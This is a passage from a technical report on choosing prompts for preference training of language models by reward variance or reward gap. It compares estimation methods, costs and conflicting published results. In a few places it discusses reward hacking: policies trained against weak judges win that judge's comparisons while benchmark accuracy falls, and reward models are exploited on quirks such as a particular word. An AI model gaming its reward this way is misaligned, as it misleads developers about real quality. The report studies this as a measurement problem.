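| 16 | 0.37 | 0.48 to 1.7 | 60% |
| 32 | 0.25 | 0.62 to 1.5 | 76% |

Estimating a prompt's mean reward takes far fewer samples than estimating its reward variance. If half of the variation in scores lies between prompts, 83% of the variation in five-response averages comes from real differences between prompts. Ten responses may therefore be enough to estimate the mean, as Xiao and colleagues concluded, but not the variance.

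Noise is especially harmful at the top of the ranking. Some prompts rank high because their variance really is high, and others because a few responses happened to get very different rewards. Suppose the average variance in the pool is 1 and a developer keeps the 30% of prompts with the highest estimates from five samples. Those estimates average about 2.1, but the prompts' true variances average only about 1.3. Because of this regression toward the mean, fresh responses to these prompts will tend to vary less than the estimates suggested, even if neither the policy nor the reward model has changed.

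*Shrinkage* corrects for it by pulling each estimate towards the pool's average:

$$\text{shrunken estimate} = \text{average} + w\,(\text{estimate} - \text{average})$$

The weight $w$ is the share of the variation in sample variances that reflects real differences between prompts. The hacking request's five scores have a sample variance of 3.26, which shrinks to 1.65 with a pool average of 1 and a weight of 0.29. A developer can estimate $w$ by generating two separate batches of five responses for each of a few hundred prompts and correlating the variances between the batches.

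Shrinkage lowers the forecasts, but it can change the ranking only if prompts have different numbers of samples. For example, a variance of 4 estimated from two samples shrinks to 1.27, while a variance of 2 estimated from ten samples shrinks only to 1.47, so the second prompt moves ahead. A developer can also shrink each estimate towards a gap predictor's forecast for that prompt instead of the pool's average. The weight on the prompt's own estimate should then be smaller, because the forecast already explains some of the real differences between prompts. This is probably the best use of a mediocre predictor, since the pilot samples can correct its mistakes.

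### What selection gains and what it costs

How much better is the selected set than a random one? If the forecasts and the true values are roughly normal, keeping the top 30% raises the average target by

$$1.16 \times \text{correlation between forecast and truth}$$

standard deviations. The 1.16 is how far the top 30% of a normal distribution lies above the mean, on average. A perfect predictor has a correlation of 1 and gains the full 1.16. A predictor with an $R^2$ of 0.2 has a correlation of $\sqrt{0.2}$, or 0.45, and gains 0.52.

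Suppose there are $N$ prompts, each selected prompt needs five responses, and the developer keeps 30% of the pool. Generating all five responses for every prompt before selecting takes $5N$ responses. Generating two pilot responses per prompt, which training can reuse, and then three more for each selected prompt takes $2N + 0.3N \times 3 = 2.9N$. Training a predictor on five responses to each of 3% of the prompts, the share that DOTA used for its warm-up, and then generating five for each selected prompt takes $0.03N \times 5 + 0.3N \times 5 = 1.65N$, not counting the compute needed to run the predictor.

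| How the developer chooses 30% | Responses | For 60,000 prompts | Gain in standard deviations | Share of the true top 30% found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.5N | 90,000 | 0 | 30% |
| Predictor with an $R^2$ of 0.2 | 1.65N | 99,000 | 0.52 | 50% |
| Two pilot samples | 2.9N | 174,000 | 0.35 | 43% |
| Five responses to every prompt | 5N | 300,000 | 0.62 | 54% |

The gains are for the prompts' true reward variance, under the same assumptions as before. The predictor does surprisingly well in this comparison because two scores give so little information about a variance. Any predictor with an $R^2$ above about 0.09 would beat two pilot samples here. The predictor's gain is still modest: with a pool average of 1, the selected prompts would have an average variance of 1.26, compared with 1.58 for a perfect selection.

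The $R^2$ of 0.2 is also an assumption. It is within the range of held-out $R^2$ values for predicting mean reward on HelpSteer2, but the gap may well be harder to predict.

Generating all five responses also shows the exact gap between them. A developer who trains with DPO on those same responses cares about that gap, not the prompt's long-run variance. Two reusable pilot samples have some of this advantage too. Part of any observed gap is still reward-model error, though.

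Pilot samples look much better when each prompt needs many responses. With 64 responses per selected prompt, random selection takes $19.2N$ responses, and five pilot samples raise the total to $22.7N$, an 18% increase for a gain of 0.62. The predictor would add less than 1% for a gain of 0.52, so neither option is clearly better. For DPO with a handful of responses per prompt, the pilot accounts for a large part of the total, and the case for a predictor is stronger.

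Training and testing the predictor can take more responses than it first appears. A test set of 300 prompts with 32 responses each takes another 9,600 responses, slightly more than the 9,000 needed to train the predictor on a pool of 60,000. *ThinkPrior*, which counts preparation separately, used a smaller model to write 4,000 responses and saved about 875 policy responses per training run. By response count, the method breaks even on the fifth run. The smaller model has 3 billion parameters and the policy has 7 billion, so if their responses are about equally long, the method breaks even in compute after about two runs.

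### Testing the forecasts

Besides held-out prompts, the test needs fresh responses from the current policy, preferably about 32 per prompt.

Rank correlation is a sensible main measure. It compares the order of the forecasts with the order of the measured values, so the forecasts don't need to be on the right scale. *TRACE* (2026), which divides a budget of responses among tasks for AI agents, uses it because relative order matters more than calibration for this. Qu and colleagues also use it for their predicted success rates, and report very small p-values. A small p-value only shows that the correlation is unlikely to be zero. With 1,000 test prompts, a correlation of 0.07 is statistically significant, but selecting prompts by those forecasts would raise the average target by only 0.08 standard deviations.

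Noise in the measured reward variances lowers a predictor's correlation with them. A predictor with a true correlation of 0.45 would show about 0.39 against variances measured from 32 responses per prompt and 0.24 against variances from five. A developer should compare the observed correlation with a perfect predictor's correlation on the same test data, which is the square root of the share of variation in the measured variances that reflects real differences between prompts.

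Correlation covers the whole ranking, but selection depends only on which prompts end up above the cut. *Recall*, the share of true high-gap prompts that the predictor selects, is therefore worth measuring too. If the true high-gap prompts and the selected prompts each make up 30% of the pool, random selection has a recall of 30%, and a predictor with an $R^2$ of 0.2 should reach about 50%. The actual gain from selection is the average measured gap of the selected prompts minus the average for the pool.

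Modrzejewski and Radzikowski have a good way to put error bars on figures like these. They draw many random samples of the test prompts with replacement and repeat the whole selection in each sample, because keeping the selected set fixed would ignore the uncertainty about which items are selected. They also found that fixed score thresholds can transfer poorly between datasets. For five of their six main reward models, a threshold that kept 30% of responses in one half of a dataset kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but 46% to 60% in a different dataset. Ranking the prompts in each new pool and keeping a fixed share is safer.

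A developer should also break these measures down by topic and prompt length, because a predictor can have a good overall correlation just by separating safety prompts from arithmetic problems.

### Signs that a predictor has failed

When a predictor has learned only length or topic, its correlation is close to zero within each topic and length band, and a regression on those two features alone predicts just as well. *ThinkPrior* tested a related shortcut, estimating a prompt's difficulty from the length of a small model's reasoning. In the first ten steps of training, 22% of response groups were all correct or all incorrect when prompts were chosen using the length-based estimates, compared with 14% using estimates from checked answers and 38% when prompts were chosen at random. Yet final accuracy on a math benchmark was 58.2% with the length-based estimates and 56.1% with the checked ones.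 This shows that a more accurate forecast needn't produce a better policy, though three runs of each are too few to show that length works better.

Loss of coverage is harder to see, since the forecasts can be accurate even when the selected set contains hardly any coding prompts. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) measures coverage by grouping the training examples into clusters and comparing each cluster's share of the selected set with its share of the pool. The measure, the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, is zero when the shares are identical and at most 0.69 (in natural-log units). Suppose four clusters make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a pool but 20%, 10%, 50% and 20% of the selected set. The divergence is then 0.085, compared with near zero for a large random sample.

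In their experiments, models fine-tuned on sets with worse coverage were generally less accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.71 to −0.90 between this divergence and accuracy. Random selection had the best coverage and often matched or beat five methods that chose difficult examples. Set size may explain part of the correlation, because smaller sets tend to have worse coverage and produce less accurate models. The experiments also used supervised fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, not preference training.

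Selecting high-gap prompts is meant to cause some divergence, so removing it entirely would defeat the purpose. A reasonable compromise is to guarantee each cluster a minimum number of prompts and fill the remaining places with the prompts that have the largest predicted gaps. Pandia and colleagues went further and ignored difficulty, making as many clusters as they wanted examples and taking one from each. This did about as well as random selection on single tasks, and it beat every other method they tried when they selected a small share of a varied mixture of tasks.

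A larger pool can make this problem worse because it contains more of the unusual items that a flawed score ranks highly. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025), several methods did worse when they chose 10,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million than from one of 200,000. But random selection also did slightly worse, so the cause may be poorer data in the larger pool. A developer who tests a predictor on a small pool should check it again before applying it to a much larger one.

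Forecasts become less accurate as the policy changes. To detect this, one can repeat the test with fresh responses during training and check whether the rank correlation falls. How quickly it falls depends on the task. Kim and colleagues found that 81.2% of the prompts that a policy fully solved in its second pass over the data were still fully solved in the third, while the policy again gave wrong answers to the rest. Permanently removing solved prompts still left peak accuracy almost unchanged, at 46.8% instead of 46.9%, and cut the average number of responses per step from 33,379 to 25,676. A preference policy could change less predictably, since it may suddenly give varied responses to a prompt it had learned to refuse when another part of the training makes it more compliant.

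None of these tests can detect exploitation of the reward model, because a good predictor will also predict the gaps that come from the word "galactic". Detecting it requires evidence from outside the reward model. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues trained policies with online DPO against judges of different strengths. The policies trained against the weakest judge often beat the original model in more than 90% of that judge's comparisons, but their accuracy on standard benchmarks could fall by more than 10 points.

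A developer should track objective benchmarks alongside the reward, and have people or an unrelated judge label some of the selected pairs. If the gaps reflect real differences in quality, the outside labels should agree with the reward model more often on high-gap pairs than on random ones. If agreement stays flat as the gap grows, the gaps may not reflect quality.

### Comparing with random selection

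The final test is to train policies on differently chosen prompts and compare them. The comparison needs to include random selection, because it is often hard to beat. Oh and colleagues compared it with a method that picks the prompts on which the policy's responses are most uncertain, then the pairs with a large implicit reward gap. The method had no consistent advantage in win rate, even though each cycle of labelling and updating took about 20 times as long. It did seem to prevent some collapses. When a small Gemma model was trained for harmlessness on randomly chosen pairs, its benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with one judge, with a standard deviation of 15.9 between runs. With the selection method, accuracy barely changed. Given that much variation between runs, comparing a single run of each arm could have been very misleading.

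The random arm should have the same total budget as the selection method it is compared with. Under the earlier assumptions, the $1.65N$ responses used with the predictor would cover a random 33% of the prompts instead of 30%, and the $2.9N$ used with two pilot samples would cover 58%. A method that beats random selection with equal numbers of prompts may lose to it with equal budgets.

*Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares its own score with random selection, with the longest examples and with the examples that score lowest. A test of a gap predictor could likewise include arms with random prompts, prompts chosen by length and topic, and prompts with the smallest predicted gaps. If the prompts with the smallest predicted gaps train the policy as well as those with the largest, the predicted gap isn't what makes a prompt useful. The test could also include a random arm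 that draws evenly from each data source. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, such a balanced sample averaged 42.2 on the smaller pool, compared with 40.9 for a plain random sample.

A sensible first test needs no predictor. The developer generates many responses to each prompt in a small pool, measures the gaps, and trains on the prompts with the largest gaps. If training on these prompts works no better than training on random ones, there is little reason to build a predictor. If it works better, the improvement is a rough upper limit on what a predictor could add.

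Once a predictor is in use, some prompts in every batch should still be chosen at random. If 10% of a batch of 128 prompts is random, 25 steps give about 320 prompts for checking the predictions, and the check needs no extra responses because training generates them anyway. Including random prompts lowers the expected gain from 0.52 to 0.47 standard deviations, but it gives every type of prompt some chance of entering the training set.

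## Do high-gap prompts improve direct preference optimization?

Several groups have measured the spread of scores directly and trained separate policies on differently chosen prompts to test whether wide gaps help DPO. Their results conflict, with some groups recommending prompts with widely spread scores and others discarding them.

### Top, random and bottom halves

Guo and colleagues ranked prompts by PVar, using five responses per prompt and an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They trained separate policies on the top half, the bottom half and a random half, and used the same reward model to pick the DPO pairs. Each cell below gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the win rate on Arena-Hard, both in percent. Chatbot Arena is a pool of 33,000 conversations with real users.

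| Policy and prompts | Top half | Random half | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2 / 32.2 | 34.9 / 31.0 | 34.8 / 30.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 / 30.0 | 33.6 / 28.8 | 32.9 / 29.2 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2 / 19.6 | 31.0 / 17.7 | 30.1 / 18.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 / 20.4 | 29.1 / 18.0 | 28.2 / 16.7 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the top half beat the random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points, with an average of 1.9. Guo and colleagues report no repeat runs, and with standard errors of one to two points, most of the individual differences could be noise. A rough estimate of the variation between runs comes from Xiao and colleagues, who trained three policies three times each on different random samples of prompts. Their length-controlled win rates had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points between runs. If that holds here too, an average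 difference of 1.9 points over four comparisons is about three standard errors from zero. The top half also stayed ahead when Guo and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01, so the benefit is probably real, though small.

Training on low-PVar prompts also helped substantially. Before DPO, the Llama policy had a length-controlled win rate of 24.8%. Training on the bottom half of UltraFeedback by PVar raised this by 10.0 points, and training on the top half raised it by 11.4. The random half beat the bottom half by only 0.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and tied it on Arena-Hard, even though about half of its prompts should also be in the top half.

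Guo and colleagues also show that the training loss fell faster and ended lower on the top half. This is weak evidence that the policy improved more. The loss is computed on the training pairs, and pairs that are easier to tell apart give a lower loss.

### PVar against the plain reward gap

Guo and colleagues compared PVar with the reward gap on prompts from HH-RLHF and WebGPT, a set of about 20,000 factual questions with answers. The table gives length-controlled win rates for the Llama policy when reward models of three sizes were used to select the prompts.

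| Prompts and size of reward model | Top half by PVar | Top half by reward gap | Bottom half by PVar |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, 8 billion | 35.1 | 34.7 | 35.0 |
| HH-RLHF, 3 billion | 35.8 | 33.7 | 34.9 |
| HH-RLHF, 1 billion | 36.4 | 35.3 | 33.8 |
| WebGPT, 8 billion | 35.4 | 34.9 | 33.7 |
| WebGPT, 3 billion | 36.3 | 34.6 | 33.6 |
| WebGPT, 1 billion | 35.2 | 34.3 | 34.1 |

Selecting prompts by PVar beat selecting them by reward gap in all six rows, by 1.1 points on average. The high-gap half beat the half with the lowest PVar by only 0.4 points on average, and lost to it in two rows. This comparison has no random half, so we can't tell from it whether selecting by reward gap is better than selecting at random. It may not be, since the random and bottom halves were close in the earlier experiment.

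On HH-RLHF, PVar's advantage over the reward gap in raw win rate fell from 2.0 points with the largest reward model to 1.0 with the smallest, and its advantage in length-controlled win rate was biggest with the middle one. These results don't support the paper's claim that PVar's advantage is greater with the least reliable reward model.

It is a little surprising that the two measures differ at all, because with five responses per prompt, the halves they select probably share most of their prompts. Any difference would then have to come from the minority on which they disagree, such as prompts with one extreme response and four similar ones.

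### The top 10% against everything

Guo and colleagues report that training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest PVar produced a better policy than training on the whole dataset. The length-controlled win rate was 34.3% with the top 10% and 32.5% with all the data. On Arena-Hard it was 30.3% against 28.8%. The raw win rate was 37.0%, compared with a peak of 36.5% for the full-data run. They call this last difference significant, although it is well within one standard error.

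The experiment didn't include a policy trained on a random 10% of the dataset. DPO seems to get most of its improvement from a fairly small number of prompts. Two policies that Xiao and colleagues trained on a random 30% of UltraFeedback scored only 0.9 and 1.4 points lower than when trained on all of it. Training on a random 10% might also have come close to training on the full dataset, in which case selecting prompts by PVar would explain only part of the result. One strength of the experiment is that the labels came with the dataset, so the reward model used to select the prompts didn't also determine which response was better.

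### When a wide gap counts against a prompt

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, start from nearly the opposite idea. If a prompt is vague or garbled, the policy has to guess what the user wants. Some guesses will be good and others bad, so the gap will be wide and the worst response poor. Their method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), treats both as signs of a bad prompt. The main experiment goes like this:

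1. Take 20,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.
2. Have Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 64 responses to each, score them with a reward model called ArmoRM, and pair the best with the worst.
3. Keep a prompt only if its rejected response is above the median in both reward and length, and its reward gap is below the median.
4. Train with DPO on the 4,538 prompts that remain.

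The table shows how much each part contributes. WildBench is a benchmark of 1,024 hard queries from real users. In the second row, the rejected response is the one a quarter of the way up the ranking rather than the worst.

| Prompts used for DPO | Number | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| All, with a less extreme rejected response | 20,000 | 48.2 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
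| Only those with good, long rejected responses | 6,762 | 57.1 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| The same, minus wide gaps (RIP) | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

RIP's improvement is large, much larger than anything from PVar. But nearly all of it comes from the two conditions on the rejected response. Removing wide gaps as well discarded a third of the remaining prompts and added 0.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, 0.8 on Arena-Hard and 0.1 on WildBench. (The paper's list of thresholds prints the sign for the gap the wrong way round, as if RIP kept the wide ones. The counts agree with the text. Prompts with good rejected responses should mostly have small gaps, and 67% of them passed this last condition.)

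Yu and colleagues also tried each condition separately. They measured the average ArmoRM score of the trained policy on a validation set:

| Half of the prompts kept | Validation score |
|---|---|
| No filter (all prompts) | 0.1831 |
| Highest chosen reward | 0.1839 |
| Highest rejected reward | 0.1857 |
| Longest rejected response | 0.1857 |
| Smallest gap | 0.1854 |
| Largest gap | 0.1799 |

Training on the prompts with the largest gaps was worse than training on those with the smallest, which contradicts the usual advice. However, the gap is the chosen reward minus the rejected reward, so it can be wide because the best response is very good or because the worst is very bad. A high chosen reward helped slightly, but a low rejected reward made results worse. The small-gap half probably does well mostly because its rejected responses are decent. These figures are less independent than the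 benchmark results because ArmoRM selected the prompts, labelled the pairs and scored the result.

RIP also beat unfiltered WildChat prompts at equal training-set sizes, so the smaller training set doesn't by itself explain the improvement. A filter that used a large model to judge prompts kept a similar number, 4,299, but the model trained on them reached only 45.5% on AlpacaEval 2. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama policy, RIP kept 17,725 of 40,000 prompts and raised the length-controlled win rate from 54.3% to 67.7%.

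RIP's filter is unsuitable for safety prompts when developers want a harmless policy. GPT-4 declined to answer about 12% of the WildChat prompts, and RIP removed all of them. Refusals are short and ArmoRM tends to score them low, so these prompts fail both conditions on the rejected response. Guo and colleagues use a request for help with hacking a computer as their model of an informative prompt, but RIP would discard prompts of this kind. The benchmarks in both papers measure general instruction following, not whether the policy refuses properly, and Yu and colleagues leave safety evaluation to future work.

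The two views of a wide gap also lead to opposite ways of writing new prompts. Eva, from Ye and colleagues in 2024, generates new prompts from those with large reward differences. Self-RIP, from Yu and colleagues, shows the policy eight prompts that passed the RIP filter and has it write another one like them. Training on 20,000 of these gave a length-controlled win rate of 53.6%, compared with 49.1% for new prompts modelled on unfiltered ones. Filtering the new prompts too, by the reward and length of the rejected response only, raised the win rate to 60.2%. New prompts can differ from old ones in clarity, topic and difficulty at once, so a good result from either method is weak evidence about the effect of the gap.

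### Easy prompts and a stronger policy

Xiao and colleagues rank prompts by mean reward. They compared the hardest quarter of UltraFeedback with an equal number of prompts drawn from the rest. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last column is an average over three random draws.

| Policy | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Same number of easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
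| Tulu 3 8B | 18.1 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 |

Hard prompts were clearly worse for Tulu and somewhat worse for Mistral, but made almost no difference for Llama. Dropping them slightly improved Tulu and Mistral. Keeping only the easiest 30% of prompts gave the best results. Each cell below again gives the AlpacaEval 2 result, then the Arena-Hard result.

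| Prompts used for DPO | Tulu 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 34.4 / 38.8 | 29.2 / 21.2 |
| Random 30% | 33.5 / 34.1 | 27.9 / 20.2 |
| Easiest 30% | 38.9 / 40.1 | 31.4 / 23.1 |

Xiao and colleagues tried several percentages, and 30% scored highest on AlpacaEval 2 itself, so the figures for that benchmark may be slightly inflated. But the results on Arena-Hard also favor the easiest 30%. With two other reward models, training on the easiest 30% beat training on the full set by 3.1 and 2.5 points.

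They also tried, without success, to make the hard prompts useful for training. First, they picked the chosen response from 20 samples instead of 5, which should widen the gap on average without changing the prompt. Tulu's win rate was 33.2% and 33.6% in two versions, slightly below the 34.4% for ordinary training on the full set. Taking the chosen responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave 34.4% in one version and 26.1% in another. So a wider gap on the same hard prompts didn't help, at least when it came from a better chosen response.

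### Easy prompts are not easy pairs

Part of the conflict comes from two uses of the word "easy". Xiao and colleagues call a prompt easy if its mean reward is high, whereas in work on selecting pairs, an easy pair is one with a wide reward gap. A prompt whose five responses all score about 10 is therefore easy, but any pair of those responses is hard. Xiao and colleagues don't report the reward gaps of their easy and hard prompts, so their results neither support nor contradict the advice to train on wide gaps.

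The best evidence on the effect of the gap itself comes from *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* by Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues. They investigated why wide gaps work better in some studies and narrow gaps in others. Their experiments treat a reward model as an *oracle*, so the gap measures a real difference in quality by definition. Training on pairs with wide gaps consistently produced better policies than training on pairs with narrow ones, especially for smaller base models. The advantage remained when they added noise to the reward estimates. Training on only the 20% of pairs with the widest gaps often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the post-training compute.

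Other work on pairs agrees:

- *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) trained with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of several gap levels. Pairs with wider gaps gave higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2.
- *Mixed Preference Optimization* (2024) found that 20,000 easy pairs from HH-RLHF gave an average reward of 1.907, compared with 1.859 for all 80,000.
- Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, argue for wide gaps mainly as a way to train reward models, and report that the conclusion carries over to DPO.

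Wide gaps should help DPO even when every label is right, because the same update raises expected reward more when the gap is wider. As the analysis of the training update showed, the first update is equally strong at every gap if the reward model assigns the labels. But if a policy becomes one percentage point more likely to write the better of two responses, its expected reward rises by 0.06 when the gap is 6 and by only 0.001 when the gap is 0.1. Noise in the scores shrinks this advantage but shouldn't reverse it as long as the scores are right on the whole, which fits the result with noisy rewards.

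This evidence is about which pair of responses to use for each prompt, rather than which prompts to use. *ActiveUltraFeedback* also reports better DPO policies from large-gap pairs than from random ones, but it chose each pair from 30 responses to the same prompt. Most of the prompt experiments already use the pair with the largest reward gap for every prompt, and they test which prompts to leave out.

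### How often the bad response occurs

The reward gap also ignores how often the policy writes the worse response. Suppose it does so with probability $p$, and the worse response scores $g$ points less than the better one. In the one-parameter policy used earlier, the gain in expected reward from a given DPO push is proportional to $p(1-p)g$. Compare two prompts:

| | Even split | Rare failure |
|---|---|---|
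| How often the worse response occurs | 1 in 2 | 1 in 64 |
| Reward gap | 4 | 8 |
| Relative gain from the same push, $p(1-p)g$ | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| Highest possible PVar | 0.125 | 0.008 |

The prompt with an even split of responses gains eight times as much as the prompt with a rare failure, even though its reward gap is half as large. PVar reflects this difference because few random pairs of responses to the second prompt include the rare failure. Ranking by reward gap would put the second prompt first.

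What a wide gap indicates depends on how many responses are sampled. Guo and colleagues drew five per prompt, which would include such a rare failure less than 8% of the time, so a wide gap in their data usually reflects a difference that comes up often. Yu and colleagues drew 64, which would include the failure nearly two-thirds of the time. Many of their wide gaps could therefore come from single bad responses, and both a high-PVar rule and the RIP filter would drop those prompts. The two papers' findings may therefore be more consistent than their recommendations suggest.

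The evidence for this is indirect. RIP's benefit grew with the number of responses, from 0.0039 points of validation score with 8 samples to 0.0067 with 64, but more samples also make all its measurements more reliable. Rare failures also can't explain the HelpSteer2 result, because each prompt there has only two responses, scored by human raters. With two responses, PVar and the gap rank prompts identically, yet the small-gap half still had a slightly higher validation score than the large-gap half (0.1480 versus 0.1448). The difference is small and comes from a single reward model's scores, and Yu and colleagues give no benchmark results for those halves.

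### Other explanations for the conflict

**Noisy prompts.** GPT-4 rated about 32% of the WildChat prompts as low quality. Filtering by rejected reward cut this to 8%, while filtering by gap only cut it to 27%. So noise helps explain why RIP works, but a wide gap is a poor sign that a prompt is noisy. Yu and colleagues write that the wide-gap prompts they inspected were often technical questions that lacked some detail, and were not necessarily low quality. Prompts from real users also don't seem to reverse the effect of spread in general, because PVar helped more on Chatbot Arena than on UltraFeedback.

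Response length is a strong candidate for explaining RIP's gains. On HelpSteer2, the best filter kept only prompts with long rejected responses, without using the gap or the reward. This alone raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.2% to 34.6%. One possible reason is that short rejected responses usually come with longer chosen ones, so the policy learns about length instead of quality from those pairs. RIP doesn't work by making the policy's responses longer, since on WildChat the average response to AlpacaEval 2 fell from 2,134 to 2,048 characters.

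Response length accounts for part of the result in the experiments on difficulty. After training on the hardest quarter of prompts, Tulu wrote responses averaging 1,502 characters, compared with 2,112 after training on easier prompts. The raw win rates differed by 13.3 points, but correcting for length reduced the difference to 5.3. There is little sign of a length effect for PVar, where the top half's average advantage over the random half was 1.2 points in raw win rate and 1.9 after the correction.

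**Model capacity.** Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that examples beyond a model's capacity harm training. Models learned the examples in much the same order from run to run, and the harmful examples were the ones they learned late. They report that dropping these examples improved win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9% to 16% over ordinary DPO. An ordering from 3-billion-parameter models worked less well for a 7-billion-parameter policy, which suggests that difficulty depends on the model.

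Wibisono and colleagues found that wide gaps help smaller models most, which is consistent with this. Xiao and colleagues also attribute Llama's tolerance of hard prompts to its greater capacity, but Tulu and Llama both have 8 billion parameters. The two models differ in their earlier training, as the Tulu version had only supervised fine-tuning, while Llama Instruct had already been through preference training. A simple capacity explanation doesn't fit the RIP results either, because the 70-billion-parameter policy gained more from filtering than the small one. Capacity also can't explain why Guo and colleagues disagree with Yu and colleagues, because both used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

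A pair with a wide reward gap is of little use if the policy has already learned to separate the two responses. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) therefore select pairs with small implicit gaps, and report better efficiency and alignment. This doesn't contradict the results in favour of wide gaps, since a pair can have a wide reward gap and a small implicit one. Such pairs are arguably the most useful, because the reward model clearly separates the responses and the policy hasn't yet learned to. Huang and colleagues have proposed a metric that combines the two gaps.

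In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) also combine them, but favour pairs with large margins. They treat the implicit gap as additional evidence about which response is better, to reduce the effect of errors in any one reward model. So a large implicit gap can mean that the label is probably right or that the policy has nothing left to learn from it. A small gap can mean that the policy has not learned the preference yet or, as Gao and colleagues would warn, that it cannot. Measuring the implicit gap at two points in training would help to distinguish the two causes of a small gap, because the gap grows only if the policy can learn the preference.

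In the clustering experiment, grouping by reward gap beat random selection but fell short of DOTA, which fits the idea that the gap alone doesn't capture what the policy has learned. But when Oh and colleagues kept the pool of prompts fixed and varied only the judge and how pairs were selected, their method, which favours large implicit gaps, had no consistent advantage over random selection. Differences in what the policy had already learned also can't explain the main disagreement about prompts, because Guo and colleagues and Yu and colleagues started from the same trained policy.

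When the same reward model selects the prompts and labels the responses, its mistakes, such as overrating lists, affect both which prompts are chosen and what the policy learns from them. A benchmark judge with the same bias would score the result as an improvement. The main experiments of Guo and colleagues, Yu and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues all have this weakness, so it makes all their conclusions less certain but doesn't explain why they differ. The two exceptions are the top-10% experiment on UltraFeedback and RIP's test on HelpSteer2, and each still found a benefit from its own method.

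However, Guo and colleagues used a reward model from the Skywork family, while Yu and colleagues used ArmoRM. The two models' rankings by mean reward were similar, but their rankings by gap may agree less. It would be useful to rank the same pool with both.

### An experiment that would separate the gap from the worst response

The data best support the explanation about the rejected response. When a gap is wide because the worst response is poor or short, the prompt tends to be bad for training, and RIP gets nearly all of its benefit from removing such prompts. Even so, a pair tends to be good for training when the oracle rates one response much better than the other.

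A more direct test would sort prompts into bands by the reward of their worst response, then train one policy on the prompts with the widest gaps in each band and another on those with the narrowest. Within a band, a wider gap means that the chosen response has a higher reward. Both policies should get the same number of prompts and rejected responses of similar length, and a third policy should train on a random sample of prompts from each band.

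The comparison also needs enough runs to detect the effect. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.8 points, three runs per arm would give the difference between two arms a standard error of about 0.7 points, which is small enough to detect an effect as large as PVar's average of 1.9 points. A developer would need around 20 runs per arm to detect an effect of 0.7 points, the amount that RIP's condition on the gap added on AlpacaEval 2, and an effect that small probably wouldn't justify building a predictor.

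## Do high-gap prompts improve reinforcement learning from human feedback?

A wide gap can affect the policy more directly in RLHF than in DPO. Experiments show that a wider spread of rewards makes the reward rise faster. It is much less clear that choosing high-gap prompts leads to better responses, partly because the best-known experiments changed the reward model and kept the prompts the same.

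### Same prompts, different reward models

Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They used ArmoRM as a substitute for true human preference. They trained five weaker reward models on ArmoRM's labels for 80% of UltraFeedback, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy's own responses, and used the prompts in the remaining 20% for reinforcement learning. The sixth reward model was the artificial one described earlier, which ranks every pair correctly but puts the scores closer together on half of the prompts.

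| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Correct ranking, squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Across the first six reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in the model's own score after one epoch, and 0.83 with the increase in true reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with the increase in true reward, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's responses and −0.51 on UltraFeedback's. The squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training with a weaker reward model improved the policy more than training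 with ArmoRM's own scores. But with longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the weaker models and could start to fall.

The rank correlation between variance and true gain was 0.71 across only six reward models, and a value at least that high would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Variance is also confounded with accuracy on the policy's own responses, because the five trained models rank in the same order on both and only the artificial model separates them.

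In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed between policies. RM-Gemma-2B, the least accurate of the four on a standard benchmark, produced the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own score the most, but without a matching increase in the true reward.

These results support prompt selection only indirectly, because they compare average variance across whole training runs. A developer choosing prompts wants to know whether prompts with more variance improve the policy more under the same reward model. The squeezed model comes closest to testing this, because half of its prompts contribute almost nothing to training. Dropping those prompts would have saved the compute spent on them, but the prompts themselves were not bad, since ArmoRM's original scores separated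 their responses well. The experiment supports skipping prompts with almost no variance, but it does not show whether prompts with very high variance are better than those with moderate variance.

### Changing the prompts

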